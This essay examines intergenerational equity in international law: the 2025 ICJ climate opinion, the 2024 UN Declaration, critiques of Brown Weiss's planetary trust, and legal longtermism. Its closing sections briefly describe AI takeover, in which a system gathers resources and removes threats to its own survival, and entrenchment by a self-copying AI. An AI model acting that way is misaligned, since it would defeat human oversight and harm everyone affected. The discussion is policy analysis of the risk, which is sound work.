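In 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by Vanuatu and other small island states, asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change and what legal consequences follow for states that cause serious harm, including harm to "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (Winzer and Adolph, 2025) summarises the opinion as finding that states have binding duties to prevent foreseeable climate harm, regulate private companies and help vulnerable countries adapt.

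*ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an article on Earth.org, reports that the International Court of Justice placed intergenerational equity among the "guiding principles" that form part of the applicable law. Judges and governments should use it when they interpret and apply other rules, such as the duty to prevent environmental harm. The Court called it a "manifestation of equity in the general sense", which means that it can help a judge choose between possible readings of a rule but cannot replace the rule. A state that claims a breach therefore needs a treaty or customary rule to rely on, and can then argue that fairness to later generations supports a strict reading of that rule.

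The Court also described present generations as trustees of humanity, whose task is to preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. This duty resembles Brown Weiss's planetary trust but is less demanding. A generation could lose thousands of species and still leave its successors living in dignity, whereas her principles would also require it to leave them a comparable range of options.

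Before the ICJ's opinion, lawyers disagreed about whether intergenerational equity had become customary international law. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* (2014) found too little of either. Bertram (2022), in *‘For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow’*, found that the principle had spread through international and constitutional law for fifty years but remained mostly marginal, though ten recent climate lawsuits suggested that its influence was growing. *Beyond OPOSA* (2023) went further, arguing that courts were reinforcing it as custom. The ICJ instead called it a guiding principle, which gave it a firm place in legal argument without making it a separate obligation.

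*The climate opinion that validates us*, a column in the Philippine newspaper Daily Guardian, presents the ICJ's climate opinion as reflecting the doctrine of the *Oposa* case "almost verbatim". The two differ greatly, however, in that the Philippine court let living children sue on behalf of the unborn, while the ICJ opened no such route. ICJ advisory opinions do not bind states, although governments and other courts take them seriously as statements of existing law.

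The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its own climate opinion the same month, in response to questions from Chile and Colombia. It recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the right to a healthy environment. This right protects individuals as well as the collective interest of present and future people, and of other species, in a stable climate. The court used intergenerational equity to explain what the right requires of states, including sharing climate burdens fairly between generations.

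The Inter-American Court of Human Rights attaches intergenerational equity to a human right, which lets people in the region use the principle more directly in litigation. The principle is still not a free-standing rule. The court's reach is also much narrower than the ICJ's, and neither the United States nor Canada has ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the main treaty it interprets.

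### The 2024 Declaration and the institutions

Brown Weiss hoped for a political commitment as well as court rulings. Early in 2024 she called for a declaration at the UN's Summit of the Future and for states to affirm intergenerational equity as a principle of international law. In September the member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations without a vote. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes children now alive. States promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations, but did not recognise them as having rights.

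In the Declaration, states also committed to using the benefits of new and emerging technologies and reducing their risks through effective, inclusive and equitable governance, and to narrowing the digital divide between and within countries. They set no safety standard and named no technology that a state must restrict, so a government could cite the same commitment to support either faster development or tighter control.

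The Declaration is not binding, and the General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that begins in 2028. Much of the legal discussion concerns the ICJ's opinion. In an April paper, the United Nations University (2026) argues that the Court has established a new rule-based approach to climate change, which can only have positive consequences for future generations. That is too confident, because the opinion is not enforceable and its consequences depend on what governments and national courts do with it.

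Proposals for an office to represent future generations have become weaker as they have passed through the UN. Before the Rio+20 conference in 2012, campaigners proposed a High Commissioner for Future Generations, in some versions with powers to intervene and enforce. Member states declined and asked the Secretary-General for a report, which in 2013 outlined a much smaller role. *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* defends this outcome, arguing that a representative of people without legal rights cannot compel anyone and should concentrate on education, consultation and advice. By 2024 the Secretary-General was proposing a special envoy, mainly to raise awareness and support the Declaration.

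Several countries have set up national bodies to represent future generations. Finland has a parliamentary committee for the future, Hungary has an ombudsman, and Wales has a commissioner whose main powers are to advise public bodies and review their work. Israel had a commissioner but abolished the post. France's council for the rights of future generations was short-lived. Its chairman, the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 over the same Pacific nuclear tests that New Zealand was challenging at the ICJ. These bodies can alert governments to long-term harm, but they are easy to ignore or abolish, and future generations cannot vote to restore them.

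### Barresi on what Western states would accept

Barresi thought that the doctrine's form would keep governments from adopting it. Brown Weiss assigns planetary rights to whole generations as classes, but Barresi argued that the Western democracies, whose money any serious scheme would need, would accept only a theory built on individual rights and duties among the living. He also wanted these duties to operate within each state, because people in a stable country have a peaceful way to settle disputes, while a promise between countries may be impossible to enforce. He gives the example of rich countries trying to stop poor families from burning wood to cook.

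His contract among the living would therefore bind the citizens of each country separately. They would also promise one another to help poorer countries use the Earth sustainably where necessary to protect their own descendants.

Brown Weiss replied that developing countries would soon cause much of the long-term damage, so a theory designed for Western tastes would not be enough. She also thought that confining the theory to contracts within a country was outdated when companies, campaign groups and other networks increasingly shared power with states. Barresi accepted that developing countries had to agree, but pointed out that they would still need Western money and technology. Countries that preferred group rights could use them in their own arrangements. He also insisted that concern for future generations is different from accepting that they have group rights, and most of the treaties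 and declarations Brown Weiss cites show only concern.

Later European cases support him in part. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a climate law that left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The court relied mainly on the freedoms of young people already alive, who would face harsh restrictions later. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland for failing to protect living people from the effects of climate change. However, the German court also recognised a duty to protect future generations, even though they have no constitutional rights until they are born. Brown Weiss acknowledged that she could adopt this position, in which a duty to the unborn exists without a matching right.

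Barresi's plan has a more serious weakness in how it treats foreigners. Germans would have a reason to pay for solar power in Bangladesh, since lower emissions there would protect their own grandchildren. They would have much less reason to pay for sea walls there, which protect Bangladeshis. The duty to help vulnerable countries adapt, which the ICJ recognised in 2025, doesn't depend on whether the donor's descendants benefit.

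### Humphreys on the neglect of the living

Barresi wanted to protect future generations by other means, but Stephen Humphreys, an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, doubts that lawyers should appeal to them at all. In *Against Future Generations* (2022), he argues that this language makes the harm from climate change seem distant and shifts attention from its current victims, many of them poor and barely responsible for it, to an abstraction. It also presents humankind as a single family passing on an inheritance, he says, which hides the conflicts between rich and poor today.

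The *European Journal of International Law* published Humphreys's article and, in 2023, two replies to it. In *In Defence of Future Generations*, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla objected that Humphreys had neglected Indigenous peoples and communities in the global South. Many of them have their own traditions of duty to descendants and draw on these in present struggles for justice. In *International Law Must Respond to the Reality of Future Generations*, Peter Lawrence argued that the law must address the interests of people far in the future because today's emissions will affect them, and that it can do so without neglecting the living.

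The campaign for the ICJ's opinion is good evidence for these replies because, in this case at least, the appeal to future generations helped the people whom Humphreys feared it would push aside. People in Vanuatu are already losing land and homes to climate change, and their government asked about present and future generations together. The resulting opinion set out duties that islanders living today can use against large emitters.

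His warning applies better to legal texts that mention future generations and leave out the living poor. Brown Weiss tried to prevent this with the principle of access, but a government or court can easily adopt the rest of her doctrine without it. Goa's permanent fund, for example, saves money for people not yet born, while villagers near the mines live with dust and damaged fields. Since 2015, Indian law has also required mining companies to pay into district funds for people affected by mining, so money from the same ore can go to both groups.

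## Longtermism and AI under the planetary trust

Brown Weiss includes artificial intelligence in the planetary trust, though it is a less obvious fit than forests, iron ore or the climate. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, she writes that the trust inherently covers every action that can affect the sustainability of the planet. She wants its scope to extend "explicitly" to nuclear and other weapons, biotechnology, cyber technology and AI.

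She says almost nothing else about AI. In her introduction, she lists it among the potential threats from new technologies, and she later suggests that it could help people find common lessons in efforts to protect future generations. She does not explain how AI might harm those generations or what a trustee should do about it.

### Legal longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It influenced the research agenda that Christoph Winter, Jonas Schuett, Eric Martínez and colleagues published for the Legal Priorities Project in 2021, with AI and synthetic biology among its focus areas. Legal longtermism is the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future.

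Martínez and Winter then surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities, mostly in the English-speaking world, to find out whether they agreed. Nearly nine in ten were professors and four in five were at least somewhat liberal, according to a summary by Riley Harris. The academics rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), Martínez and Winter's post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, reports that the academics wanted roughly two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law now gives. More than 1,000 American adults gave similar answers in a separate survey.

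Most of the academics (74.5 per cent) also agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the future at least 100 years from now, and 40.9 per cent agreed that it has such ways to influence the future at least 1,000 years from now. They were less confident about AI (56 per cent) than about climate change (84 per cent). One reason may be that existing law on future generations mostly concerns nature. Of the constitutions that mention future generations, 62 per cent do so in connection with environmental protection, and only 22 per cent mention them without linking them to another theme.

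Martínez and Winter conclude that legal longtermism is common sense and even "a democratic mandate". That is too strong, because respondents could give high ratings without saying what they would give up. Harris adds that the academics wanted more protection for the living than for future generations, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the far future matters most. Martínez and Winter's later paper, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), describes the support as independent of gender, culture and politics, although Harris notes that participants living in Asia answered some questions differently.

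Another contribution to the blog debate, Verfassungsblog's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022), proposes that where the law allows several acceptable answers, judges should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. The rule is partly a response to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human ones. It goes further than the International Court of Justice did in 2025, when the court made intergenerational equity one guide to interpretation among several. A judge who followed the rule strictly might decide every doubtful case against the living poor, contrary to Brown Weiss's principle of access.

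Brown Weiss seems to have had little influence on this work. Martínez and Winter's Verfassungsblog article does not list her among its sources. Ammar Bustami's *An Intertemporal Perspective on Intergenerational Equity* (2022), part of the same Verfassungsblog debate, uses her doctrine but is about climate change. Bustami imagines an official from 2100 who travels back to 2022 and asks governments why they are breaking their duties to later generations. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a policy brief by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, starts instead from the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations. The brief discusses how governments could combine the Declaration with the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of the same date that covers AI.

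### Adding up the future or setting a floor

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the most ambitious version of longtermism. They argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which begins roughly a century from now. Like Brown Weiss, who criticises the discount rate, they refuse to favour earlier generations. They concede that their argument would fail if welfare counted even modestly less for occurring later.

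Greaves and MacAskill also share her interest in long-lived funds. They suggest that a society could save money until it finds a good enough opportunity to benefit the far future. They cite Benjamin Franklin, who invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Goa's fund, by contrast, is compensation for mining.

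The deeper difference is that Brown Weiss gives each generation an equal claim, however many people belong to it, while Greaves and MacAskill, in their main argument, add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. They weight each possible outcome by its probability to get an action's expected value. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, a trillion trillion, so a tiny change in humanity's chance of survival can outweigh almost anything else.

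They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent or more over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes, lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then save, in expectation, a trillion lives, or 100 lives if only 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come. The same $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 of a life.

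Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. Assuming 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, a sceptic might put both the risk and the share of it that $1 billion would prevent at 0.001 per cent. Each $100 would then save 0.001 of a life, and bednets would be the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of numbers unreasonable, but they accept that the issue is contentious.

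Brown Weiss's principles don't depend on these numbers. Her "no worse condition" rule sets the same minimum whether ten generations follow or ten million. Her criterion that the living need not make great sacrifices also limits what they owe to future generations.

Suppose the living can either leave the future as it is, with a total welfare of 100, or take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of doubling it to 200 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction (a welfare of 0). The gamble has an expected value of 180, so anyone who only maximises expected value will take it. A prudent trustee would refuse to stake the whole estate on one bet, even at good odds, because a loss would leave nothing for anyone.

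The equality of generations gives the trustee a further reason to refuse, because if one generation may take this gamble, so may the next. After ten rounds, the expected value would be about 35,700, but there would be a 65 per cent chance that humanity was extinct.

Longtermists can refuse the gamble too. Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism without reference to expected value, and they think that aversion to risk would strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes. Mild aversion would not be enough to justify refusing this gamble. If the value of an outcome rose only with the square root of total welfare, the gamble would still have an expected value of 12.7, compared with 10 for refusing. A better reason to refuse is that the gamble exposes everyone alive to a one-in-ten chance of death. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some moral prohibitions may hold however high the stakes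 are, and a prohibition on imposing such a risk could be one of them.

A trustee who refuses the gamble assumes that the alternative is safe. If doing nothing carried a 15 per cent chance of extinction from some other cause, and the gamble removed that danger, a prudent trustee might well take the gamble. The trust also does not specify how much risk is too much. The limit cannot be zero, since even useful research on viruses carries some risk.

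In the other case, the future is worth 10,000 units, and the living can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points by giving up 0.2 units. The expected benefit is 10 units, fifty times what they give up. The trustee and the longtermist agree here, because the measure protects the estate and takes little from the living. They disagree if the sacrifice grows. Expected value would justify any sacrifice below 10 units. If the living had only 20 units between them, they might have to give up almost half of what they have, which Brown Weiss's limit on sacrifice would rule out.

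Greaves and MacAskill reply that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option unless it violates a serious moral constraint or demands too much of them. They leave open whether there is an absolute cap on sacrifice, but say that society today is nowhere near one. If they are right, longtermism and the planetary trust could support much the same spending on AI safety for some time.

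Other philosophers object to adding up small benefits. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of views that limit such adding. On some of these views, no number of tiny benefits to separate people can outweigh a grave loss to one person. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar conflict. The trust fits these views fairly well, because a generation's claim does not grow with the number of generations behind it. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the objection risks proving too much. Their example is a British volunteer in the Second World War, who gave only a minute expected benefit to any other single person yet may still have had a duty to fight.

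The trust is less useful for deciding how much to spend when no great sacrifice is involved. If the future were worth only 100 units, the same cut in risk would be worth 0.1 units, half its cost, and the longtermist would decline. Brown Weiss's principles give no rule for how the answer should depend on the size of the future. A government choosing between asteroid detection and AI safety research needs some way to compare them. It could use expected value for this and still refuse the 90 per cent gamble.

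### Would extinction breach the trust?

Extinction is the worst outcome in both cases, but it may not count as the worst under the planetary trust. Planetary rights avoid the non-identity problem because they belong to whoever is alive in, say, 2150. But if humanity is extinct by then, no one holds those rights, so no one has received less than a fair share.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar difficulty. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction in itself is at worst neutral. They point out that this problem does not arise for many AI catastrophes, because those would leave a large population living badly.

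Brown Weiss's account of the trust's purpose suggests that the trust covers human extinction. In 1984 she wrote of a fiduciary duty "towards the human species", which exists now and which people can destroy. Forty years later she called for a declaration that would make "the survival of our planet with a robust human environment" a top priority, and a human environment must include people.

The charitable trust supports this reading. Suppose the trustees of a village school drove every family out of the village. Even if no child had gone without lessons, the trustees would have defeated the purpose of the trust, and an attorney general could act against them without finding an injured pupil.

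On this reading, the duty to prevent extinction comes from the trust's purpose rather than from anyone's rights. Thomas Schwartz's objection then applies again, since he would ask why a species' survival matters if it is better for no particular person. For a sudden catastrophe, much of the answer is that preventing it benefits people already alive. Reducing the risk that everyone soon dies by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, even without counting future generations.

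A gradual end to humanity is harder to condemn under Brown Weiss's principles. People might freely decide to have no children and leave the forests and rivers in excellent condition. No later generation would exist to benefit from the options and quality they had conserved, but the principles concern what a generation leaves behind and do not oblige anyone to have children.

AI also makes it possible that humans will die out and leave conscious machines in their place. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status, so a galaxy of happy digital minds could count as a very good future. That future would be a failure under a trust for the human species, unless the machines somehow counted as members of the species.

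### Applying the principles to an AI system

Brown Weiss has not applied her principles to any AI system, so the application here is not her view. Suppose a company is about to release a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. It could discover medicines quickly, but it might also have irreversible effects.

Greaves and MacAskill describe two such effects. In a takeover, an AI system far more capable than humans gathers resources and removes threats to its survival to pursue its own aims. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian leader uses AI to crush all opposition and then hands control to a system with the same goals. Such a system could copy itself and would not age, so its rule might last as long as civilisation.

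The principle of conservation of options is a strong reason for caution about both longtermism and AI. Entrenchment would breach the principle even if every forest, river and museum survived, because later generations might be rich and healthy yet unable to choose how they live. A cautious AI company would limit what its system controls, release it in stages and keep the ability to shut it down.

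The company might answer that new medicines and cleaner energy would make up for the risk. But on a cautious reading of Brown Weiss, medicines that the system may discover cannot make up for a permanent loss, because they do not yet exist.

Conservation of access counts against withholding the AI system. Living people are beneficiaries too, and those who die waiting for a medicine permanently lose their share. Suppose the system would prevent 500,000 deaths a year, and two more years of testing would cut the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points. The delay would result in a million deaths but save an expected 40 million people now alive, so it would be worthwhile even without counting future generations.

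If the testing would instead cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected saving among the living falls to 800,000 lives, fewer than would be lost to the delay. The decision then depends on how much weight future generations receive. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, their interests would easily be enough to justify the delay, but Brown Weiss does not specify how much weight to give them.

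Access and options also conflict when the company decides who may run the system. The company could publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and hospitals in poor countries could then use it without permission. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, so if the system turned out to be dangerous, later generations would have to live with the decision. Cheap access through an online service would meet much of the poor countries' claim and let the company withdraw the system if necessary, but it would leave those countries dependent on the company.

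The duties to give notice, consult people and assess long-term effects are easier to apply, because they do not require agreement about the odds. Brown Weiss says that assessments of the future are relevant well beyond the environment, and a government could require one before the system is released. But that government still could not protect its people from a system that a careless company builds in another country. Brown Weiss writes more generally that cooperation needs protection against free riders and the "weak link" in the group, and that states will not cooperate while they see security as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss. A government that sees AI this way has little reason to delay a release unless its rivals delay too, and the planetary trust has no institution that could make them delay.
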